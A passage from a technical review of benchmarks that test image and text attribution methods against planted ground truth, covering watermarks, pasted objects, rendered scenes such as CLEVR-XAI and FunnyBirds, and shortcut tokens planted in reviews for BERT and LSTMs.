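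The experiment did not include Grad-CAM or LIME, two of the most widely used methods. LIME might do better on the balanced networks, because it measures how the output changes when a patch is removed, so a watermark that doesn't affect the output should get a score near zero. However, removing the patch also removes the ear or paw underneath. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps of hand signs lost their sharp focus after the network's weights were randomised, and did not revert to the outlines in the image. This agrees with the 2018 sanity checks, which Grad-CAM passed. But a network with random weights is very different from a trained network that has learned to ignore a watermark, so neither result shows that Grad-CAM would distinguish a confounded network from a balanced one.

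According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, edge filters are competitive with real attribution methods on planted shapes with sharp outlines but fail on artificial brain lesions with unclear edges. Salience may therefore matter less for a faint artifact, although a method that depends on salience would probably miss it.

The maps do depend on the network. *READ* (2026), a paper on video attribution, reports that randomising the weights substantially changed the maps of every method tested, though maps that differ in detail may still put the same total score on a watermark. The result of Clark and colleagues is convincing for the one type of small network and the five methods with default settings that they tested, but none of these papers repeats their experiment with confounded and balanced training.

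### Comparing with a control model

People tend to draw broad conclusions from a few saliency maps. *ExSum* (2022) notes, about chest X-rays with a hospital's watermark, that someone who says a model relies on the mark usually means that it does so on any image that has one. An RIW of 1.89 from integrated gradients is weak evidence for this, because a network for which the watermark is not a useful cue gets 1.72. A highlighted watermark proves little unless its score is clearly lower for a control model that doesn't use the watermark.

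The best control is usually a network with the same architecture, trained on the same images but with the mark equally common in every class. The X-ray developers, for example, would stamp the timestamp on equal proportions of cancer and healthy images, train a second network, and compare the two networks' maps for the same X-rays. Highlighting of the timestamp counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the highlighting in the control's maps. They should train several networks of each kind, because two networks can differ by chance.

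*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) uses other controls, comparing maps for networks trained on brain scans with those from an untrained network and two edge filters. These controls show how much of a score comes from the image and the architecture, but not how a trained network treats a mark it has learned to ignore. A network trained without the mark can also be a poor control, because the unfamiliar mark may affect its output.

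The developers should also check that the control network ignores the timestamp, by adding it to test images and seeing whether the output changes. A network trained on balanced data may still use a translucent mark as a suppressor, and the control will then make the attribution method look worse than it is.

Once the developers have noticed the timestamp, though, running the same check on the original network is more direct than any map, provided they account for the effect that any alteration to an image can have. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) does this for two networks that use ultrasound to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The experiment replaced the ventricle in the images with similar-looking material and compared the effect with that of replacing an equal area elsewhere. Replacing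 the ventricle had six times as much effect as replacing the control area in the first network, but only twice as much in the second. In 62% of cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the area highlighted by the attribution map changed the second network's prediction.

A saliency map is therefore more useful for choosing which features to test than for showing that the network relies on them. It can also fail to highlight a feature that should be tested. In the experiment with reversed colours, three of the methods gave less weight to the area of a watermark that the network was using. Control models are essential for testing attribution methods, because a method that highlights a planted watermark equally in networks that do and don't use it has not detected reliance.

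## Objects pasted onto backgrounds

To make a composite image, an experimenter cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it onto another, for example a dog onto a bedroom. The experimenter then knows which pixels belong to the object and can pair any object with any scene. Each composite has both an object label and a scene label, so one network can learn to name the object and another to name the scene from the same images. Each network then serves as a control for the other.

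Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM on this idea. They pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene at random positions, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairs. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label gives any information about the other. They trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then tested both with parts of the images missing:

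| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each network fell to chance without the part it had learned to name and lost no accuracy without the other part.

### The three BAM scores

Let $g(f,x)$ be the average attribution of the object's pixels when a method explains network $f$ on image $x$, and $G(f)$ the average of $g$ over correctly classified images. Yang and Kim scale each map to between 0 and 1 and keep only positive attributions. The model contrast score compares the object network $f_o$ with the scene network $f_s$ on the same images:

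$$\text{MCS}=G(f_o)-G(f_s).$$

An edge filter produces the same map for both networks, so it gets a score of zero however brightly it outlines the object.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the fraction of images in which the object gets less attribution than the piece of scene it covers:

$$\text{IDR}=P\big[g(f_s,x_{\text{with}})<g(f_s,x_{\text{without}})\big].$$

Randomly chosen regions give about 50%.

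For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim start with a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels until adding it to a scene barely changes any of the network's outputs. In one example, the outputs changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. With $\delta$ the change to the image, the rate is

$$\text{IIR}=P\left[\frac{|g(f,x+\delta)-g(f,x)|}{g(f,x)}<t\right],$$

where $t$ is 10%, a threshold that they chose by eye.

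Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. The plain gradient did well on input dependence and input independence but scored low on model contrast, and SmoothGrad improved that score. Guided Backprop showed the dog's edges almost regardless of what the network had learned. In the input independence test, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the dog much more attribution than the scene underneath in over 80% of images. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" instead of scoring pixels, scored highest on model contrast, just ahead of Grad-CAM.

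The input independence results may underrate some methods. An adjusted dog can leave the output unchanged because some of its pixels raise the output and others lower it by the same amount. A method that correctly gave these pixels large positive and negative scores would fail the test, because BAM discards the negative scores.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful an object was for identifying the scene. They trained separate networks on datasets in which one to ten of the scene classes had a dog in every image. A dog identifies a bamboo forest when no other class has dogs, but is uninformative when all ten do. Removing the dog from bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when one to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did. Grad-CAM's scores correlated well with these drops. However, the drops are either large or small, with little order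 among the large ones, so a method could get a high correlation just by scoring the dog higher when the drop is large.

### What if the scene network ignores the object?

The scene network's accuracy of 94.0% with the object and 95.5% without it doesn't show whether the network uses the object. The network may ignore the object and lose a little accuracy because part of the scene is hidden, or it may respond to the object and make errors as a result. The object's correct attribution in the scene network is zero in the first case but not in the second, so the correct model contrast score is unknown, and the method with the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate.

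The comparison still supports a weaker conclusion. The object matters more to the object network in either case, so a method that doesn't show this has failed. The scaling can distort even this result, because a map with one very bright pixel on the dog's ear may have a low average over the whole dog. Comparing the object's share of the total attribution in each network would avoid this problem.

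### Backgrounds that match the label

In their 2020 dataset, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, so the background completely determines the label, whereas in BAM the scene gives no information about the object. They used structural similarity to compare maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the correct answer. The first was a mask that spread importance evenly over the background. For the second, they ran the method on the background without the animal and used the resulting map to weight the first mask.

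On the second version, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a spurious background. On the first, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared scored only 0.06 and VarGrad, the best method on the second version, only 0.08. Both tend to concentrate their scores in a few pixels, unlike an even mask, although a network may well recognise a bamboo forest from a few stems.

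The second version avoids this problem but is too easy to satisfy, since it compares a method largely with itself. An edge filter finds the same bamboo stems with or without a dog in front of them, so its two maps would differ only around the dog. The filter would probably score well without using the network. The ground truth is also doubtful, because the network could recognise the animals as well as the backgrounds.

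*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reused the design to compare integrated gradients with a smoothed and squared version of it. In one example, integrated gradients highlighted both an aeroplane and the sky, while the other method picked out the sky. The second map looks better if the network depends only on the sky, but the first could be more faithful if the network also uses the aeroplane. Adebayo and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion. Participants in their 2020 user study hesitated to reject the faulty model, and in 2022 the researchers wrote that explanations often find cues that people already suspect but seem to work poorly for unexpected ones.

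### Measuring reliance on the background

Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), has a less extreme correlation between bird and background. In its 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds are in a forest. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 with standard training averaged 97.3% accuracy when the test results were weighted to match the training proportions, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

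A network that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time, so this one must also have used the birds. No single share of attribution is therefore correct for the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained pairs of networks that would make a good relative test. With a strong penalty on large weights, standard training gave 21.3% accuracy on the worst combination, and a procedure that minimises the loss on whichever combination is doing worst gave 84.6%. The two networks have the same architecture and saw the same images, so a faithful method should generally give the background more attribution in the network with standard training.

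*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses Waterbirds to test training methods. When the species in the rare combinations changed, most existing methods lost notable accuracy on the worst combination. This accuracy depends on which birds are in the group as well as on the background, so it is only a rough measure of reliance on the background. The paper also uses a version of the dataset with corrected labels, which would be a better starting point for an attribution test.

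Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made a more controlled set of backgrounds from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, includes versions of the photographs with only the background, only the object, or the object on a background from another photograph. Networks they trained on backgrounds alone classified 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% by chance. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers found a background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

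Accuracy on pasted objects can fall because the background is misleading or because the pasting leaves rough edges. Xiao and colleagues separate these effects by comparing objects on random backgrounds with objects on backgrounds taken from other photographs of the same class. Their results for two ResNet-50 networks show why this matters:

| Training data | Original photographs | Background of the same class | Random background |
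|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Both networks lost about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but the second seems to rely more on the background. It lost 14 points when the background stopped matching the class, while the first lost 6. Most of the first network's loss had already occurred when the background still matched. Across all the networks tested, the loss from mismatched backgrounds ranged from 6 to 22 points.

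Images with the object removed can also contain clues to the object besides the background. Networks trained only on objects still classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, apparently because the size of the filled-in area is a clue to the object.

The most useful network for attribution tests may be one that Xiao and colleagues trained on images with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on background-only images was only 15%, so it is close to a control that ignores the background. Its saliency maps highlighted more of the object than those of an ordinary network, but the paper shows this for only two images. A proper comparison would score the maps over the whole test set.

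For some purposes, a neutral background is better than a random one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, isolates the object's contribution by pasting the object onto a black background, a white background, or random noise whose strength falls with spatial frequency. Noise would be the best of the three for an attribution test, because a black background would favour integrated gradients with a black baseline.

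### A digit beside an uninformative block

The scenes in all of these datasets may contain some evidence about the object. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) removed that possibility with BlockMNIST. Each image has two stacked blocks. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the null block contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The order of the blocks is random.

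Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the null block almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks, as did integrated gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion. Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, their term for maps highlighting places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top, and the methods highlighted only the digit.

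A simpler case shows how leakage can happen. Suppose an input has ten positions, all zero except for one of the first five, which contains the label as $+1$ or $-1$. A network can solve the task by adding up the first five positions:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5.$$

Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, although four of them are empty. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network can learn a solution with the same pattern, and a network with 10,000 hidden units did so in practice. The gradient correctly shows that a signal in an empty position would change the output, but it doesn't show where the signal is in this input.

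Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to cause errors, removed the leakage. The ten-position example suggests why. An adversary that can shift every position by 0.35 can change the sum of the first five by 1.75, which is enough to reverse the answer. A robust network has to ignore small values, so its gradient at the empty positions falls to zero. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against shifts of this size, its gradient picked out the position with the signal.

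In BlockMNIST, it is certain which block carries information about the label, but not what the networks use. If occlusion highlights the null block, covering that block must have changed the output, though not necessarily the predicted class. The network may only have reacted to an unfamiliar image, but the null block may also have influenced the original output.

### Grids of disconnected images

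In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) changed the network as well as the data to rule out such influence. They started from an existing test, the grid pointing game, which arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. The network is confident about each photograph on its own. The score for a class is the share of positive attribution that falls in its cell, so a uniform map gets 25%. However, if the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the network's output for the other, so attribution in the wrong cell could be correct.

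Their alternative, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classifier. No pixel in one cell can affect another cell's output, so any attribution to the other cells when explaining one cell's output is wrong. Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

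Grad-CAM made this error because it averages the gradient, giving each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. A feature map that responds to dogs' ears therefore highlights the ears in the disconnected cell too. If the two responses were equally strong, half of the attribution would go to a photograph that can't affect the output. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradient, avoided the error. RISE, which covers random parts of the image, also did poorly, because irrelevant pixels share credit with relevant ones visible at the same time.

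The gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop were all nearly perfect on DiFull. This is weak evidence for them, because the gradient across a missing connection is always zero. Even Guided Backprop passed, although its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. DiFull also doesn't test whether a method finds the right pixels inside a cell. On the ordinary grid, the four methods spread their attribution over the input pixels with little relation to the cells.

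Part of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid comes from explaining only the last layers of the network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied them at the same layer. Blurring the pixel-level maps also helped, depending on the architecture. On VGG11, which has no batch normalisation, heavily blurred integrated gradients outperformed Grad-CAM because nearby positive and negative scores cancelled out. Blurring did not help gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers.

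Few real networks have such separate cells. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a follow-up, acknowledges this and also uses a version called DiPart. Each cell keeps its own classifier, but the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so some information can cross the borders. In the 2022 experiments, the results for DiPart and DiFull were very similar. DiPart is more natural but lacks DiFull's guarantee, because attribution just across a border may be correct.

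## Rendered scenes with controllable parts

An experimenter who renders images from a 3D model can remove an object without leaving the hole that cutting it out of a photograph would leave. To remove a bird's beak, for example, the experimenter deletes it from the model and renders the scene again, which reveals whatever was behind it. The renderer also produces an exact mask for every part, and the experimenter decides which parts determine the class.

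Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, made an early dataset of this kind, called an8Flower, from a single 3D model. In one version, six classes differ in the colour of the flower. A second version adds six classes in which the stem is coloured instead. A third has two classes, one with balls on the flower and one with thorns on the stem. They rendered each class from 40 viewpoints, then cropped and rotated the pictures to get 1,000 per class. They scored saliency maps by intersection over union with the distinguishing part. Their own method, which first selects a few internal features that predict the class, had the highest average score.

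In the version with balls and thorns, a network could classify every image correctly by looking only for thorns. It would recognise the other class by the bare stem, but the mask for that class marks the balls.

### Questions about rendered objects

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek, uses a task where the relevant object changes from question to question. Each image shows three to ten simple shapes on a grey surface, and the network must answer a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" An attribution method that always highlights the most conspicuous object can't do well.

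A short program generates each question and also supplies the mask. For the question about the cyan sphere, it filters the objects by size, colour and shape until one is left, then looks up that object's material. That object is the ground truth. To get exact outlines, Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own colour.

Complex questions have several defensible masks. For example, one program finds the shiny objects, picks the only sphere among them, and then finds the other objects of the sphere's size. The narrowest mask contains just the sphere. A wider one adds the objects of the same size, and the widest also includes the other shiny objects.

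Arras and colleagues tested a network that combines a small convolutional network for the image with a recurrent network for the question, and compares every pair of image locations, taking the question into account. It answered 98.2% of 39,761 simple questions and 93.3% of 100,000 complex ones correctly. They scored maps only for correct answers, because false predictions would add noise. For complex questions, they also excluded counting questions, which the network answered less accurately, and questions about whether an object exists when the answer is no, because there is no object to highlight.

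They used relevance mass accuracy, which is the attribution share of the mask, and relevance rank accuracy. The last column is for complex questions with the narrowest mask:

| Method | Share on target | Rank accuracy on target | Share on any object | Share on target, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85% | 72% | 96% | 82% |
| Excitation Backprop | 80% | 69% | 90% | 78% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 53% | 97% | 67% |
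| SmoothGrad | 60% | 49% | 73% | 49% |
| Guided Backprop | 58% | 53% | 72% | 65% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 58% | 52% | 73% | 64% |
| VarGrad | 58% | 46% | 72% | 48% |
| Gradient | 49% | 34% | 66% | 45% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 31% | 56% | 39% |
| Deconvolution | 18% | 21% | 29% | 17% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 17% | 32% | 15% |

Excitation Backprop is equivalent to a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. The best LRP variant used the same rule, but with a special rule for the input layer.

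These are best-case results, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method whose attributions best matched the masks for simple questions. Integrated gradients got 71% with a grey baseline but only 27% with a black one, which would have put it below gradient times input. LRP did very poorly with the ε-rule in every layer. A developer without masks could easily have picked these worse settings. Part of integrated gradients' 97% on objects also comes from the grey baseline, which nearly matches the background, as in AttributionLab.

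The attribution shares are hard to compare with those from other benchmarks, because Arras and colleagues generally summed the squares of the three colour channels' scores, which gave the highest shares. In the earlier 10 × 10 toy map, squaring would raise the share on the mark from 40% to 80%. Grad-CAM gives each pixel a single score, which they didn't square, so its 9% share makes it look further behind than it is. Its rank accuracy, which squaring wouldn't change because the scores are positive, was also the lowest, but on large objects it rose from 17% to 55%, level with the plain gradient, so much of Grad-CAM's problem here is its coarse resolution.

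Arras and colleagues say their results contradict the 2018 sanity checks, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed. But a map can pass those checks and still be too coarse to fit a small sphere. The result for Guided Backprop is more surprising, because about four-fifths of its attribution on objects fell on the target, although every scene had at least three objects. An edge filter would outline the same objects whatever the question, so Guided Backprop was doing more than detecting edges in this network.

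### What a correct answer leaves open

The target object contains enough information to answer a simple question, but a correct answer doesn't show that the network used only that object. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, but only a few, because a guess between two answers is wrong about half the time and only 1.8% of the answers to simple questions were wrong.

Even a network that works out the answer may use pixels outside the mask. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave out shadows, which could reveal an object's shape. The surface around an object could help the network correct for lighting when it identifies a colour, which would make the surface a suppressor. The network also adds up contributions from all pairs of locations, including pairs without the target, so other objects can change an answer's score without changing which answer scores highest.

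As a check, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. The attribution shares of the three best methods changed by at most 2 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the target whatever the question. This check is somewhat circular because it uses attribution methods to validate the ground truth for testing them. A more direct check would be to render the scene again without the other objects and see whether the answer's score changes. If it does, some of the 26% of attribution that integrated gradients placed on other objects may be correct.

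### Removing parts of a bird

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) do intervene on the scene in *FunnyBirds*. Their dataset has 50,000 training and 500 test images of cartoon birds, each with a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings on a neutral body. The 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings make 2,592 combinations, and the dataset uses 50 random ones as its species. Lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary at random.

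A bird without a beak would be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore remove random parts from half of the training images, and label each of these images with every species that fits the remaining parts. The network learns to handle missing parts, so if its output drops when a part is deleted, the drop is much less likely to be caused by the image being unfamiliar.

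Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for the species, $x\setminus p$ the same scene rendered without part $p$, and $M_p$ the mask of the part, widened slightly to include its edges. The true importance of the part and its attribution are

$$g_p=f(x)-f(x\setminus p),\qquad A_p=\sum_{i\in M_p}s_i.$$

Suppose a network gives one bird a score of 12 for the correct species, and removing each part has these effects:

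| Part | Score without it | Drop | Attribution on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 7.0 | 5.0 | 30 |
| Wings | 9.0 | 3.0 | 40 |
| Beak | 11.0 | 1.0 | 15 |
| Feet | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Eyes | 11.8 | 0.2 | 10 |

The correctness score compares how the parts rank in the last two columns. The map swaps the tail with the wings and the feet with the eyes, so the rank correlation is $\rho=0.8$. Hesse and colleagues rescale this to between 0 and 1 with $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$, which gives 0.9. They then average the scores over the test images. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

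To measure completeness, they count a part as highlighted if its share of the attribution exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 12%, the tail, wings and beak count as highlighted. They render the bird with only these parts and check that the predicted species stays the same, then render it with only the feet and eyes and check that the prediction changes. They also check that the highlighted parts are enough to identify the species. Another score penalises highlighting any part whose removal lowers the output by less than 5%, since otherwise a map could do well by highlighting everything. They choose the threshold that best balances these scores.

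Contrastivity tests whether the map changes with the species being explained. Hesse and colleagues pick two other species that each share two parts with the bird, such as the tail and beak for one and the wings and feet for the other. The map for the first species should give more attribution to the tail and beak than the map for the second does, and less to the wings and feet. An edge filter would score zero, as it does on BAM's model contrast score.

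The renderer can also swap a part. Hesse and colleagues used pairs of birds that differed in one part to test a method that explains a classification by exchanging regions between two images. On average, 1.65 exchanges per pair didn't match a part with its counterpart on the other bird.

### Results by method and architecture

Hesse and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each cell gives completeness, correctness and contrastivity:

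| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95, 0.67, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.59, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.65, 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91, 0.75, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.55, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.70, 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.56, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.84, 0.55, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.54, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.91, –, – | 0.86, –, – | 0.90, –, – |
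| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.90, 0.74, 0.95 |

Grad-CAM had the best average on VGG16 but not on the other two networks. A version of LRP designed for transformers had the best average on the transformer. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's maps as binary masks, so LIME has only a completeness score, and their published average counts the missing scores as zeros. LIME does produce a coefficient for each patch, so its low average of about 0.3 reflects how they scored it more than the method itself.

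Most methods scored lowest on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that existing methods find the important areas but can't reliably rank them, or that an attribution map is too simple to describe the network. The score may also be too strict. It penalizes swapping the feet and eyes in the example as heavily as swapping the tail and wings, even though the feet and eyes hardly matter. If a network used only one part and the other four drops were noise, a map that correctly put that part first would still average only 0.75. BagNet, a network that scores small patches separately and combines the results linearly, got 0.76 for its built-in maps. These maps should describe the network unusually well, so a score in the 0.70s may not be a bad result.

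Deleting one part at a time can also miss redundant evidence, as in the earlier example of an OR of two inputs. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are species, so the tail, wings and beak usually identify the bird without the feet and eyes. On average, about 0.2 of the other 49 species would share all three with a given bird. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness score assumes that the network processes each part separately. Five parts have only 32 subsets to render, so an experimenter could calculate exact Shapley values for the parts. The network was trained on some incomplete birds, so these renderings would resemble its training images.

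### Newer uses of rendered scenes

Researchers still use FunnyBirds to test new methods. *Tell me why* (2025) uses it because photographs rarely come with precise part outlines, and evaluations often have to draw a fixed-size box around a single marked point. *SIC* (2025) reports 0.97 for completeness, 0.72 for correctness and 0.95 for contrastivity for a network that explains its classifications by similarity to examples. *ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) use the same protocol, and the latter tests methods on the three trained networks that come with the benchmark. Testing on the same networks makes results comparable, but a method could come to suit these three in particular. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the transformer, some individual scores changed by more than 0.1, so small differences between methods on one trained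 transformer may not be meaningful.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* extends part deletion to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in the nine methods tested.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) measures reliance in another way, using 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered rooms. A ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer classified an object's shape, and the colour of the wall behind it was correlated with the shape. Reversing the correlation at test time shows how much a network relies on the wall colour. DECAF compares two renderings that differ in one factor, reveals both gradually, and records how the difference in the network's output develops. Across 52 training checkpoints, its measure of reliance on the wall colour correlated at 0.94 with vulnerability to the reversal. This is easier than producing a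 saliency map, because the experimenter specifies which factor to change.

### The gap to photographs

Cartoon birds have flat colours and clear outlines, and their backgrounds don't reveal the species. Hesse and colleagues also tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results changed little, so the researchers kept the simpler images. This shows that visual clutter alone makes little difference. Photographs are harder mainly because their backgrounds often carry information about the label, and because a texture such as fur has no boundary along which an experimenter could cut it out.

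Hesse and colleagues argue that their findings seem to apply to real images because they agree with earlier research. But some rankings differ even between rendered datasets. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI and first on FunnyBirds with VGG16. The two benchmarks use different networks and objects of different sizes, and FunnyBirds sums scores over a whole part, which penalizes a coarse map less. Integrated gradients beat gradient times input on both, but on CLEVR-XAI this depended on the choice of baseline.

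Architecture also affects attribution scores on photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues used their composite proxy, ARCC, to score ten methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a baseline input, scored highest on VGG11 (0.54) and lowest on the vision transformer Swin-Tiny (0.07). A developer using a rendered benchmark should therefore at least run it on the architecture they plan to explain.

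Hesse and colleagues recommend using benchmarks of natural images alongside theirs, but those benchmarks lack ground truth. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for example, compares 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines that mark the objects rather than the pixels the networks used.

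## Shortcut words planted in text

An attribution method for text scores each token (a word or part of a word). Planting a cue is simpler in text than in images, because an inserted word has exact boundaries and doesn't cover anything up. Researchers can also model planted cues on real shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text, largely ignores the rest of the review.

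A rating like this has several tokens in a fixed order, and "3" alone doesn't make a review negative. Bastings and colleagues therefore plant three types of shortcut. They use new tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that never occur in the original data, so no real review contradicts the rule. Suppose the original review is "A slow film with a wonderful ending", with a positive label:

| Shortcut type | Altered review | New label | Rule |
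|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | A slow #0 film with a wonderful ending | Negative | #0 means negative and #1 means positive |
| Token in context | A slow #0 film with a wonderful contoken ending | Negative | The same, but only if "contoken" is also present |
| Ordered pair | A #0 slow film with a wonderful #1 ending | Negative | Whichever of #0 and #1 comes first gives the label |

Bastings and colleagues add these altered reviews to the original data, making it 20% larger. They insert the tokens at random positions, with the two tokens of a pair at most 50 tokens apart.

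For the two-token shortcuts, they also scatter single tokens through some of the original reviews, which discourages the model from ignoring "contoken". Without this step, any special token would also reveal that a review was synthetic, and the model might learn to treat such reviews differently from real ones. The step can't be used with a single-token shortcut, because a lone #0 in a positive review would break the rule.

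The two-model test described earlier confirmed that the models relied on the shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues also used test reviews in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and the attribution results were very similar.

### Rankings for BERT and LSTMs

The experiment used two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments. Reviews in SST2 average 20 tokens, and those in IMDB are about ten times longer. In Toxicity, the set of comments, 9% of the examples are toxic. Bastings and colleagues compared BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token after another. They measured precision at $k$, with $k$ equal to the number of shortcut tokens. Each cell gives the precision on SST2, IMDB and Toxicity:

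| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.41, 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask-token baseline) | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
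| BERT, LIME (3,000 samples) | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME (3,000 samples) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |

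The best method for BERT was the L2 norm of the gradient, which some researchers had dismissed because it has no sign. On the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry signals past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

Testing only the easiest shortcut would have made gradient times input look more reliable than it was. On the LSTM, it was perfect for single tokens, but its precision fell to 0.35 on IMDB when the token needed a context. Finding both shortcut tokens there required going down an average of 212 places in its ranking, compared with 161 in a random one. The method gives signed scores, so it may have scored one of the tokens as evidence against the prediction and ranked it near the bottom.

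The settings also matter:

- **Baseline for integrated gradients.** For single tokens in IMDB, precision on BERT was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.
- **Output.** Explaining the predicted probability instead of the raw score reduced the precision of integrated gradients with the mask token from 0.69 to 0.27 for single tokens in Toxicity. It had little effect on the other gradient methods.
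- **Samples for LIME.** For single tokens in Toxicity, precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. LIME fits one coefficient per token, so 100 samples are too few to determine the coefficients for a review of 200 tokens.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine cases. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token, to a standard size before using it. Shrinking the embedding towards zero then does not affect the later layers, so the path from the baseline to the input adds no information.

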